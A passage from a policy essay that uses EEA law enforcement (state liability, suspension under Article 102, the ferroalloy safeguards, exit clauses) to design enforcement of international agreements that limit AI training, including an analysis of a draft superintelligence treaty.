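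The state is liable for a court's decision only in exceptional cases, where the court has manifestly broken EEA law. Besides the factors that count in other state liability claims, judges should consider what position EEA or EU institutions had taken and whether the court had asked for an advisory opinion. A decision that manifestly contradicts existing rulings of the EFTA Court or the Court of Justice always counts as a manifest breach.

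Norwegian law had allowed such lawsuits only if a court had overturned or amended the decision, the decision had lapsed before an appeal could be heard, or the official responsible had been convicted of a crime. The EFTA Court held that states may not impose extra conditions like these. It also rejected the argument that only full judgments can give rise to liability, because the Supreme Court could then prevent liability by refusing to hear appeals.

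Svoboda worries that if a national court's failure to request an opinion counts heavily against the state, a voluntary procedure becomes compulsory in practice. In the EU, breaking an actual duty to refer does not by itself make an error manifest, so he thinks not asking should count for even less in the EEA. The EFTA Court's wording, that a failure to ask "may be particularly relevant", is compatible with his view. It also gives judges a good reason to ask, because a court that requests an opinion and follows it is very unlikely to make the state liable.

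The ruling would not have clearly decided the shipyard case, because the Supreme Court had an opinion before it and relied on an exception that the opinion allowed. The NAV convictions look more like manifest errors, since the courts overlooked an enacted rule and didn't ask anyone about it.

*Dartride* is itself an advisory opinion, so Norwegian judges had to decide what to do with it. The state appealed against Eidsivating's next decision, and the Supreme Court assigned the appeal to a grand chamber of 11 justices (Supreme Court of Norway, *New grand chamber hearing*). The grand chamber's order of 11 June 2026 concerned how far Norway's conditions for such lawsuits must give way, not whether Dartride is owed any money (Supreme Court of Norway, *EEA law state liability*, 2026).

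### Who has to cooperate in an AI agreement

An AI agreement would depend on a similar range of people. The table lists those who matter most, why they might cooperate, and who could notice if they stopped.

| Who | What they must do | What they gain | Who would notice if they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing office | Apply the agreed limits to every developer | Shared test results and expert help | Foreign reviewers who check a sample of its decisions |
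| Customs officers | Record where advanced chips go | Other states' shipping records | The exporting state, when the figures do not match |
| Prosecutors | Charge national companies as readily as foreign ones | Evidence from abroad | The surveillance body, from published case figures |
| Government lawyers | Tell judges about unfavourable rulings | The judges' trust | The surveillance body, if it may take part in the case |
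| Judges | Request an opinion when a rule is unclear | Protection for the state against damages claims | The surveillance body, if refusals are public |
| Security services | Pass on warnings and admit inspectors | Warnings from others | Possibly nobody |

A general duty of loyalty is worth including because it covers evasions that the drafters did not foresee. But it is too vague to guide a busy official, so the treaty should also include a few specific duties. The Norwegian cases suggest which ones.

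The highest national courts should have to either request an opinion on an unclear rule or publish their reasons for not doing so. The joint court would need to answer quickly, perhaps within 30 days if a training run is under way, or judges would have a good excuse not to ask. A court that disagrees with an opinion should be able to ask one more question, but should then follow the answer. This would settle in advance whether "advisory" opinions are binding, though states that want their own courts to have the last word may refuse it.

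Agencies should have to send their internal guidelines to the surveillance body, because one wrong guideline can mislead everyone who relies on it. An agency that loses a case should also have to report within, say, 60 days whether it has decided similar cases in the same way. Such a duty might have exposed NAV's error in 2017.

NAV was too strict, so the people it harmed had a reason to appeal. An AI licensing office is more likely to be too lenient, and a developer will not complain about being told it needs no licence. Reviewers therefore need to examine the cases in which the office decided that no licence was necessary, as well as the licences it granted. They should come from another state and see the facts before they see the office's conclusion, so that they do not repeat its mistakes.

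### Parties without independent courts

In countries where judges follow the political leadership, cooperation depends on a few people at the top. They can make every agency comply by issuing a single order, perhaps faster than a democracy could, but they can also withdraw that order overnight and in secret.

Besides extra inspections, the agreement needs somebody to correct the licensing office's decisions. A review panel with members from both pillars could do this if the state has promised in its own law to suspend a licence whenever the panel asks. The state could break that promise, but the other parties would know within days.

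Arbitration under private contracts could replace some court proceedings against companies. A chip supplier could require each buyer to accept arbitration in a neutral country over any breach of the licensing rules. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitral awards, so a buyer that lost could face claims on its assets in many countries. This would not work against a company that keeps all its assets in its home country, or against a military.

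Courts also hear complaints from ordinary people, and this function is the hardest to replace. The surveillance body can offer a confidential channel abroad, but informants may still risk prison at home, so the agreement should rely mainly on evidence that does not depend on them.

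## Choosing the response to a breach

A government that wants to keep its promises will usually correct a mistake once a court or an agency points it out. A less willing government can lose in the EFTA Court and still leave its law unchanged, and then the matter returns to the diplomats. The EEA Agreement gives them four options: suspending part of the agreement, taking safeguard measures, taking rebalancing measures, and withdrawing.

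### The four tools

If Norway ignored a judgment against it, the EU could take the dispute to the Joint Committee and, if that failed, use a safeguard measure or the suspension procedure in Article 102.

The drafters wrote Article 102 for a slightly different case, in which an EEA EFTA state will not accept a new EU rule. Under the *Agreement on the European Economic Area*, the procedure runs as follows:

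1. The Joint Committee works out which part of an annex the new rule directly affects.
2. If the committee cannot agree to add the rule, it looks for another solution, such as accepting that national law already has an equivalent effect. It has at least six months for this.
3. If it finds no solution, a provisional suspension of the affected part begins after another six months, unless the committee decides otherwise.

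The committee decides by consensus, so the EU can bring about a suspension by rejecting every alternative, but it has to wait at least a year. If a government accepts a rule in the committee and its parliament then refuses consent, suspension can follow one month after the state gives notice. A parliament that openly votes no therefore faces a quicker penalty than a government that keeps the rule away from the committee.

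A suspension hurts both sides, because companies in the EU and in the EEA EFTA states lose the common rules for the field concerned, though they keep rights they have already acquired. If only Norway refused, Iceland and Liechtenstein would probably lose the same rules too. The size of the penalty depends largely on how broadly the committee defines the "affected part".

Safeguard measures do not require a breach. Under Article 112, a party may act alone if it faces serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties that are confined to a sector or region and likely to last. It must notify the other parties and normally wait a month before acting. It must also limit the measure to what is strictly necessary and discuss it with them every three months. If the measure upsets the balance of the agreement, Article 114 lets the other parties take proportionate rebalancing measures.

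In the EEA, arbitrators can review both safeguards and rebalancing measures, and their decisions are binding. They can rule on the size of a response, but no court can decide, at one side's request, whether the other side broke the agreement. Fredriksen (2025), in *The Relationship between the EU and the EFTA States*, regards the lack of an effective court for such disputes as an underlying problem of the EEA.

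### Norway and the postal directive

No suspension appears to have ever taken effect. *The Swiss-EU Institutional Agreement*, by the Swiss think tank foraus, says the parties had not once used the EEA's procedure for disputes between the two sides in 25 years. The closest thing to a test came when Norway refused the EU's third postal directive.

The 2008 directive abolished the last postal monopolies, which covered letters under 50 grams. Opponents in Norway feared that competitors would take the profitable city routes and leave the state-owned Norway Post to serve remote villages at a loss. The Labour Party, which led the government, voted against the directive at its conference in April 2011. The next month the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the EU that Norway would not accept it.

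The EU could have used Article 102 to seek the suspension of the common rules on postal services. That would have been a modest penalty for Norway as a whole, but an awkward one for Norway Post, which owned a company that delivered letters in Sweden's open market. The EU never carried out the suspension. Norway elected a conservative government in autumn 2013, and the new ministers dropped the objection. Parliament passed a new postal law in 2015, and the monopoly ended on 1 January 2016.

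The episode is weak evidence that threatening suspension works. Norway resisted the directive for about two and a half years without losing any part of the agreement, and it gave way after an election that was mostly about other things. The threat may have strengthened the directive's supporters, but nobody can tell whether the EU would have carried it out if the old government had stayed in power.

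Energy has since become the main area of dispute. In Naturvernforbundet's *Call to provide Norway with a deadline* (2024), Norwegian groups led by the country's largest nature conservation organisation asked the European Commission to set Norway a date for adopting the EU's 2012 directive on energy efficiency, so outside pressure can evidently have support within the country it targets. *Renewable energy guarantees of origin*, an article about the certificates that prove electricity came from a renewable source, mentions rumours that the Commission was willing to suspend part of the energy rules. Traders worried about this even though nothing had happened, so a threat can do harm before anyone makes it formally.

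In January 2025, Norwegian politicians were resisting EU laws on energy efficiency, renewables and the power market (Kurmayer, 2025). Within days the dispute broke up the governing coalition. It continued after that, and Teige reports in *Does Norwegian Aluminum Count as European?* that on 17 November 2026 the EEA Council again called for faster action on overdue energy rules.

### How much depends on the EU's size

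The EU's economy is roughly forty times as large as Norway's. If a suspension cost each side €1 billion a year, the loss would be about 0.2% of Norway's annual output but less than 0.01% of the EU's. Both sides formally have the same tools, but the EU can afford to use them far more easily.

The clearest example is a dispute over ferroalloys, mixtures of iron with manganese or silicon that steelmakers add to steel. The European Commission opened an investigation into rising imports on 19 December 2024 and imposed limits 11 months later, for an initial three years, according to Reed Smith's *EU introduces safeguard measures on ferro alloys imports* (2025). The limits also cover imports from Norway and Iceland. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2351* (2025) cites Articles 112 and 113 of the EEA Agreement as part of its legal basis. The trade association Assofermet pointed out that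 the EU had always left the two countries out of its earlier measures on steel, according to SteelOrbis' *EU proposes TRQ to reduce ferro-alloy imports by 25 percent*.

Norway sold the EU an average of 535,210 tonnes a year between 2022 and 2024. S&P Global reported that Norway's quota for the first year of the limits was 401,405 tonnes, or 75% of that average, and that Iceland's quota was also 75% of its earlier sales. Importers may have to pay duties on anything above the quota, and they learn the duty only at customs.

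The EU did not accuse Norway or Iceland of breaking a rule when it introduced safeguard measures on ferroalloys. Trade commissioner Šefčovič argued in *Answer given by Mr Šefčovič on behalf of the European Commission* (2025) that the two countries supplied 47.4% of the EU's imports at prices below EU production costs, which caused serious difficulties in one sector. A senior official told reporters, including Argus Media, that the agreement "explicitly" allows safeguards. Norway's prime minister replied that the agreement ruled out these particular safeguards, according to the Norwegian government's *The European Commission has decided to introduce safeguard measures on ferroalloys* (2025). The three ministers who responded that day promised to review the effects and talk to the EU, but none of them mentioned rebalancing measures.

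The EU has the stronger case that it may use safeguards against EEA partners, because Article 112 plainly provides for them. It is harder to say whether these particular limits were strictly necessary. Norway could ask arbitrators to rule on the scope of the limits, but even a win might do little for its relations with the EU, its largest customer.

Other cases show that the larger party does not always get its way. In March 2020 the EU restricted exports of protective equipment against Covid-19 and, by oversight or by choice, did not exempt its three EEA partners. Customs officers stopped several shipments. The three states called an emergency meeting of the Joint Committee, and the Commission exempted them within five days in return for a guarantee that they would control their own exports. A similar dispute over vaccines in 2021 took six weeks of high-level diplomacy to resolve. The Commission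 never admitted a breach, but Fredriksen notes that Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, asked for the same treatment over vaccines and did not get it. The EEA Agreement seems to have helped the three states even though they had no way to punish the EU.

The EEA EFTA states can also penalise poorer EU members themselves by withholding the grants they pay them, which total about €3 billion for 2021–2028 including Norway's separate scheme. When Hungary tried to take control of money meant for independent groups in 2014, the three states stopped paying, and they eventually withdrew its entire allocation of more than €200 million. Hungary threatened legal action, but only the EU as a whole can start a dispute under Article 111, and the Commission would not help. The rules on who may sue therefore protected small states that had penalised a larger one.

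Market power is probably still the main reason the EEA EFTA states comply, since they need the EU's market far more than the EU needs theirs. Legal arguments helped them when the EU had little to lose by giving way, but failed when the EU had an industry to protect. The economies of the United States and China are much closer in size, so neither country could count on the other to give in, and each could do the other serious harm.

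### Measured retaliation in trade

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, if a state loses a case and does not comply, the winner may retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits, but only up to the harm it suffers. Arbitrators set the amount. They count only harm after the deadline for compliance, so a state can keep whatever it gained from the breach before then.

Trade retaliation works best for large economies. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on steel, and the following year it lost a WTO case over them. The EU was ready to tax about $2.2 billion of American goods, some of them from politically important states, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the United States over online gambling. Arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by ignoring American copyrights and patents, up to a value of $21 million a year, because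 higher tariffs would mostly have hurt its own shoppers. More than a decade after the WTO gave final permission, Antigua had still not used it.

Retaliation also depends on a final ruling, and states can now prevent one by appealing to the WTO's empty Appellate Body.

Switzerland's new treaties with the EU take a similar approach, but they are not in force because Swiss voters have yet to decide on them. If one side breaks a treaty and ignores the arbitrators, the other may take compensatory measures under that treaty or another of the internal market treaties. The side facing the measures can ask the arbitrators whether they are proportionate. Where a dispute turns on EU law, the arbitrators must follow the Court of Justice. An earlier draft, which Switzerland abandoned in 2021, had the same rule. foraus warned that without a surveillance authority like the EEA's, the Commission would have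 to raise every complaint against Switzerland, which would make disputes more political.

If states can respond to a breach in other fields, such as trade, even a small breach can have serious consequences, so a state will think harder before committing one. The stronger side can also target whatever would hurt the other most, and a proportionality review can only partly prevent that. An AI agreement would still need to allow some responses in other fields, because responding in the same field, for example by suspending one's own AI limits, is often unsafe.

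### What international law allows, and why copying is dangerous

If an AI agreement contained no rules on responses to a breach, general international law would apply. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. After a material breach of a treaty with many parties, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as when a state rearms in violation of a disarmament treaty. This rule would probably cover a limit on AI training, so a single forbidden training run could legally free every other party to start its own.

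Retaliating against a trade breach by copying it does limited economic harm. If each side closes its postal market, for example, some companies lose business and customers pay more. Copying a training run that could produce an uncontrollable system endangers people everywhere, including those in the retaliating state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each forbidden run carries an independent 2% risk of a global disaster. If one side carries out a run and a rival responds with its own, the combined risk is almost 4% (1 − 0.98²). If each side ends up carrying out five runs to keep up with the other, the risk reaches about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The runs might also become riskier as the developers hurry.

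States still have a serious argument for copying a violation. A state that fears domination by a rival with a stronger model may prefer a 4% risk of disaster to falling behind, and the threat to match any violation may deter the first one. Nuclear deterrence has a similar logic. But a nuclear threat can deter without anyone firing, whereas a state that wants to match a rival quickly has to keep chips, staff and plans ready for the forbidden run, and those preparations look much like a breach. The parties would do better to threaten a different response, one painful enough that nobody feels compelled to race.

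Countermeasures offer more choice because they need not concern the rule that the other state broke. A government could answer a forbidden training run by withholding chips it had promised to deliver under a trade agreement. It must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must not involve force, must be in proportion to the injury, and must stop once the other state complies.

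The difficult part of choosing a response is making it proportionate to the breach. WTO arbitrators can estimate how much trade a tariff has prevented, but a training run that causes no accident leaves no comparable loss to estimate, even if it exposed a billion people to danger. An AI agreement should therefore list the permitted responses to each kind of breach in advance, instead of leaving the parties to argue afterwards about what is proportionate.

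### Responses that do not copy the breach

The table compares five possible responses.

| Response | Who feels it in the offending state | Who else pays | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip supplies | AI developers, after some months | Chip makers and the states that host them | To hold back a rival over a trivial breach |
| Closing markets to its AI products | Companies with foreign customers | Those customers | To protect companies at home |
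| Ending access to shared research | Laboratories and companies | Everyone, if the research concerns safety | To keep useful results from competitors |
| Suspending its vote | The government | Hardly anyone at first | To silence an opponent before a close vote |
| Keeping a deposit | The treasury | Nobody directly | To raise money from invented breaches |

Stopping chip deliveries slows the offending state down without adding to the shared danger, but it does not stop a training run that has already begun. If two rivals each have a million advanced chips and double their stock every year, a one-year cut-off leaves the offender with half as many as its rival, but it can still use its own million to finish the forbidden model.

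Few countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so cutting off an offender's supply would be quite easy to organise, but most of the cost would fall on Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Other parties should share that cost, or the producers will look for reasons not to act. A long cut-off also encourages the offender to build its own factories, which would permanently remove the threat of another cut-off.

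The larger problem is that the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening China with a cut-off adds little. An AI agreement would have to grant access to chips, perhaps in monthly deliveries, before its parties could threaten to withdraw that access.

A faster method would act on chips that have already been delivered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a processor to each AI chip to check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. Some proposals would give the parties keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any party could stop a violation by withholding its key (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

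Such a switch could stop a run, which none of the other responses can. It could also shut down hospitals and power companies that use the same chips, and a government might use it in an unrelated quarrel. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals who distrust each other's designs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. This guards against hidden back doors, but it may also let either side lock the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. As an example of what buyers might tolerate, Aarne and Petrie mention a rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The parties would have to agree on who may trigger a halt, and for which chips, before installing anything.

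Closing markets can hurt large AI companies within weeks, because they earn much of their revenue abroad, but it would have little effect on a military laboratory. Customers would have to replace the offender's models, so governments may hesitate when their own companies use them. The ferroalloy case shows the risk of abuse, since a government with an industry to protect can usually find a legal reason to restrict imports. A temporary ban should cover only the companies involved in the breach, unless the government itself was responsible.

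Excluding a state from joint work on more capable models is a reasonable penalty, but the state should keep its access to safety research, because a state that has just trained a dangerous model especially needs it. Incident warnings and emergency contacts should also continue whatever happens. The Vienna Convention similarly bars states from responding to a breach by suspending the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people.

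Suspending a state's vote does little harm to the other members, but the state may respond by ceasing to cooperate. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and in 2019 the assembly let the delegation return with its voting rights, although Russia still held Crimea. The EU can also suspend a member's voting rights, but only after the other governments unanimously find a serious and persistent breach, and it has never done so.

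A deposit is harder to escape than a penalty collected after a breach, because someone else already holds the money. Forfeiting it works as a response to a late report or a weak regulator. But any deposit a large state would agree to pay is small compared with the possible value of a forbidden model. A neutral fund should keep forfeited deposits, so that no party gains by proving a breach.

These penalties can be combined in stages. Under Article 102, suspension happens unless the parties agree to prevent it. That rule is worth copying, but its timetable is far too slow. In an AI agreement, chip deliveries could stop automatically within a few days of a finding that a forbidden run was under way, and resume when inspectors confirmed that it had ended. The accused state should have no vote on lifting the penalty early. Arbitrators could review the penalty's size afterwards, as they can in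 the EEA. Researchers' draft treaty on superintelligence goes further and provides for protective actions against states that threaten its limits.

An automatic stop increases the damage from a false accusation, so it should be short and easy to reverse. A week without chip deliveries does little harm to a wrongly accused state, but waiting a week to respond to a real violation could let the violator complete a sizeable part of a prohibited training run.

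### When a state wants to leave

If a state can lawfully escape its obligations by withdrawing, the penalties for breaching them mean little. An EEA state can leave on 12 months' written notice, without giving a reason. The other parties must then hold a diplomatic conference to adjust the agreement. No state has ever left this way. When Britain left the EU, some lawyers argued that it remained a party to the EEA Agreement, but Fredriksen reports that all sides agreed to treat its EU withdrawal as ending its EEA membership too. They negotiated separate treaties and never used the exit clause.

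Easy exit probably makes the EEA stronger. Norway's government can tell voters that the country is always free to leave, and Norway stays because leaving would put its access to the EU's market at risk. But easy exit would probably weaken an agreement to limit AI training unless the agreement offered separate benefits, because a state that left would gain the freedom to train larger models and lose only its rivals' restraint.

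Finke examines exit terms for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. In the example, NATO members and China have joined, but some less capable states have not. No party can switch off another's chips, so a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events.

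A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but Finke sees two drawbacks. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the last months preparing to expand, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows exactly when to lobby. Giving a new body five years to write the conditions for relaxing the restrictions resembles the 1985 treaty on the ozone layer, whose parties first promised research and left binding cuts for later. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and leave only the conditions for later.

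The four-month notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Its length is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. This is short for a treaty, since only 28% of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

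The notice period may be shorter than it needs to be. An outsider that has finished its data centre still has to train the model, so members could wait a few more months before it caught up. They would also want the extra time to prepare for a member's departure. But construction times may fall, and an outsider might hide its plans until the building was nearly complete. A longer notice period, with a shorter one for a threat that the inspectors confirm, would deal with both problems.

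If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty without such a clause only if all parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but the test is strict.

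The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, fits this advice less well than Finke suggests. It let parties leave, but only after about 14 years and with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later. This precedent supports a long minimum term more than it supports a treaty without an exit.

An "extraordinary events" clause may do little to restrain a state that wants to leave a treaty. In two withdrawals from nuclear treaties, the departing state decided for itself whether events were extraordinary enough. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many other parties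 still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

An exit clause can make an AI agreement stronger. Governments that are unsure how dangerous AI will become are more willing to accept strict limits if they can leave later, and a state that can leave openly has less reason to cheat in secret. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months. If a state gives four months' notice and admits inspectors until it leaves, the others have eight months' warning before it can finish the model, whereas they may have no warning if it cheats.

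A withdrawal clause weakens the agreement when a state loses little by leaving. A state can then threaten to leave whenever it wants a concession, and the others will keep their own laboratories ready in case it does. A departing state can also keep the benefits it gained from membership, as North Korea could keep the nuclear expertise it had acquired.

An AI agreement could reduce these risks by requiring a departing state to observe every limit and admit inspectors throughout the notice period. Chip deliveries under the agreement would stop on the day the state gave notice, and it would have to return or switch off the chips it had already received. A state under investigation should not be able to leave until the investigation ends, but this restriction should have a time limit so that rivals cannot keep the state in the agreement indefinitely. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear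 Weapons similarly keeps a withdrawing state bound if it is party to an armed conflict, until the conflict is over.

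## Testing the design on AI agreements

The most detailed draft of a treaty to limit AI training sets up no court, and its two most powerful parties sit on the council that decides whether anyone has broken it. However, its deadlines are hours or days, compared with months in the EEA.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a proposed treaty, with a commentary on each article. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty and describe most of its numbers as best guesses.

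### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners must also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility.

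An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can admit others. Every positive decision requires consensus. A technical body does the daily work, but each Council member can veto that body's decisions, and the Council can recall the body's Director-General at any time. The EFTA Surveillance Authority is better protected, since only a court can dismiss its members.

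A dispute goes through three steps:

1. A party that suspects another notifies it, the Director-General and the Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.
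3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

Scher and colleagues took much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The convention gives an accused state ten days to answer, which they cut to five. The convention's council can also recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the United Nations.

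The draft makes an important change to the convention's rule on challenge inspections. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, whereas the draft requires every Council member to agree first, and an accused member does not have to abstain. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American data centre, and China an inspection of a Chinese one. To compensate, the draft lets both countries use their intelligence services to run their own verification, and it requires the technical body to share everything it learns with both of them.

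The protective actions are the harshest part of the draft. If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence or is about to, a party may act without the Council's permission to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its aim, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if it follows the rules.

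The commentary argues that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. That may be true between the parties, but the legal basis is weak. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and states outside the agreement have not consented to its terms.

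Under the definitions, any unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. The accuser therefore does not have to prove intent, but a company that exceeds the limits through careless accounting could give a foreign government grounds for an attack.

### One forbidden run under two procedures

Suppose a company starts a training run of 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, and plans to finish in 100 days. That would take roughly 2,300 H100 chips working at half their rated speed. On day 10 an engineer reports the run to the surveillance body and to another government. The company's own government denies that the run exists.

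Two recent cases against Iceland show how long the EEA procedure can take. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Application* (2025), Iceland missed a deadline of 1 April 2024 to put a consumer protection directive into its law. The Authority sent a formal notice on 17 July and a reasoned opinion on 4 December, giving Iceland two months to respond each time. Although Iceland never disputed the breach, the Authority didn't go to court until 11 June 2025, 329 days after the notice. On the same day, it brought a similar case about a directive on the sale of goods. The EFTA Court decided that case 182 days later, in its *Judgment of the Court of 10 December 2025 in Case E-14/25* (2026).

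A case against a government that denies everything would probably take longer. Iceland contested a case about pension transfers, and the EFTA Court ruled on it on 16 June 2026. The case number shows that the Authority had brought it by the end of 2024, so the court took at least 532 days to decide.

The table applies these durations to the invented run. It makes the EEA process look faster than it is, because it assumes the formal notice goes out on the day of the tip. In the consumer case, the Authority sent the notice 107 days after the missed deadline. The draft agreement sets no time limit for the Council's decisions, so the table assumes two days to approve an inspection and three to make a finding.

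| Day | EEA-type procedure | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Formal notice | Notice to the accused government |
| 12 | | Government acknowledges the notice |
| 15 | | Government denies the run |
| 17 | | Council approves an inspection |
| 18 | | Inspectors enter the site |
| 21 | | Council finds a violation and restricts the company |
| 87 | Government denies the run | |
| **100** | **The run ends** | **The run would have ended** |
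| 150 | Reasoned opinion | |
| 212 | Deadline for compliance passes | |
| 339 | Case reaches the court | |
| 521 | Judgment, at the pace of the sale of goods case | |
| 871 or later | Judgment, at the pace of the pension case | |

When the run ends, the EEA-type body has a denial on file but has not yet written its reasoned opinion. The EU's own court would not have resolved the case in time either. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union took an average of 20 months to decide direct actions, a category that includes cases against member states.

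The draft produces a result with 79 days to spare. Even if the Council took 30 days over each of its two decisions, the finding would come on day 76. But this is true only if the company's government has neither a seat on the Council nor an ally there. If the company is American or Chinese, its government can stop the procedure on day 17, leaving the other side with only its spies, sanctions and the protective actions.

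At a steady pace, the run passes the 10^24 limit on day 10, the day of the tip. By day 21, the company has a partly trained model that has already used about twice the permitted computing power. An order to stop must therefore also cover the saved copies of the model, or the company can later resume training from where it left off. The lower threshold helps because the run passes 10^22 operations in under three hours and is illegal without approval from then on, so inspectors do not have to wait until the run becomes dangerous.

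### Whether a faster order would close the gap

An EEA-type court could order a halt while it considers a case, but only once the case is before it. On the timetable above, that would be day 339.

Much of this delay comes from practice. The Surveillance and Court Agreement requires only that the state have an opportunity to submit its observations, and it lets the Authority set the deadline for compliance. If the Authority allowed three days for observations and three for compliance, it could send the notice on day 10, the reasoned opinion on day 14 and the application on day 18. If the judges then took a week, an interim order would arrive on day 25.

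A court can issue a halt order within a week. On 20 July 2017 the European Commission sued Poland over logging in the ancient Białowieża forest, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice ordered a halt on 27 July. Poland kept felling trees, which it said was necessary for public safety, so in November the court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. By then, the hypothetical run would be over. The EFTA Court cannot threaten a state with such a penalty.

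An AI agreement should therefore let the surveillance body ask for an interim order as soon as it sends its first notice. The order should be addressed to the company as well as the government. The written procedure can follow, since it is too slow to come first. In the sale of goods case, the deadline for other governments' observations fell 133 days after the application, according to the EFTA Court's *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland* (2025).

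The other remedy is a duty to stop that applies without an order. The draft already has one. A party that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, and may resume it only with the technical body's approval. The weakness is that the duty begins only when the party discovers the run, so a government can deny knowing of the run and claim that the duty never applied.

A better trigger would be an event that the accused government does not control. The agreement could require the site to power down its chips if the government misses the five-day deadline or refuses entry, or if inspectors cannot account for a set share of the chips' use. In the example, refusing entry on day 18 would itself be a breach and trigger the shutdown that day.

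EEA law has a slower version of this idea. In October 2025 the Authority sued Iceland for failing to implement a cybersecurity regulation, and the EFTA Court's *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland* (2025) also lists the duty to provide information among the issues. Failing to provide information can therefore be a separate breach, and one that is easier to prove.

False alarms would be affordable if they were rare. A five-day shutdown of 2,300 chips wastes 276,000 chip-hours, or about $830,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, and a common fund could reimburse an innocent company for that. But the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a rival aimed all of them at one site and each caused a five-day shutdown, the site would lose 100 days a year. The agreement would therefore also need a limit on inspections of each site.

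The two remedies can establish within about two weeks that a government is in breach, so that the agreed penalties start while the run is still under way. They cannot physically stop a government that is determined to let the run finish.

### Three agreements compared

How much this matters depends on who signs and what they promise. Three quite different agreements seem possible:

- **A shared evaluator.** A group of middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, agrees that no advanced model may go on sale in their countries until a joint institute has tested it.
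- **Association with the EU.** Countries outside the EU adopt its AI Act in return for access to its market, as the EEA EFTA states are preparing to do.
- **A US–China limit.** The two leading AI powers cap the computing power that anyone under their control may use for training.

The scores below are rough judgements. A 5 means that conditions favour EEA-style enforcement, and a 1 means that they work against it.

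| Test | Shared evaluator | Association with the EU | US–China limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a breach | 4: earlier access to a new model | 4: some extra investment | 1: possibly a decisive lead |
| Dependence on the other side | 3: each needs the joint experts | 5: each needs the EU's market | 2: each mainly fears the other |
| Independent national courts | 5: in nearly all likely members | 4: in most, but not all | 2: in one of the two |
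| Speed of detection | 4: days for a missing test, longer for a poor one | 2: often years | 2: weeks at a declared site, perhaps never at a hidden one |
| Reversibility | 3: good unless the weights are public | 4: parliament can amend the law | 1: almost none |

It would be a mistake to add the scores up. Independent courts cannot compensate for a breach that nobody can undo.

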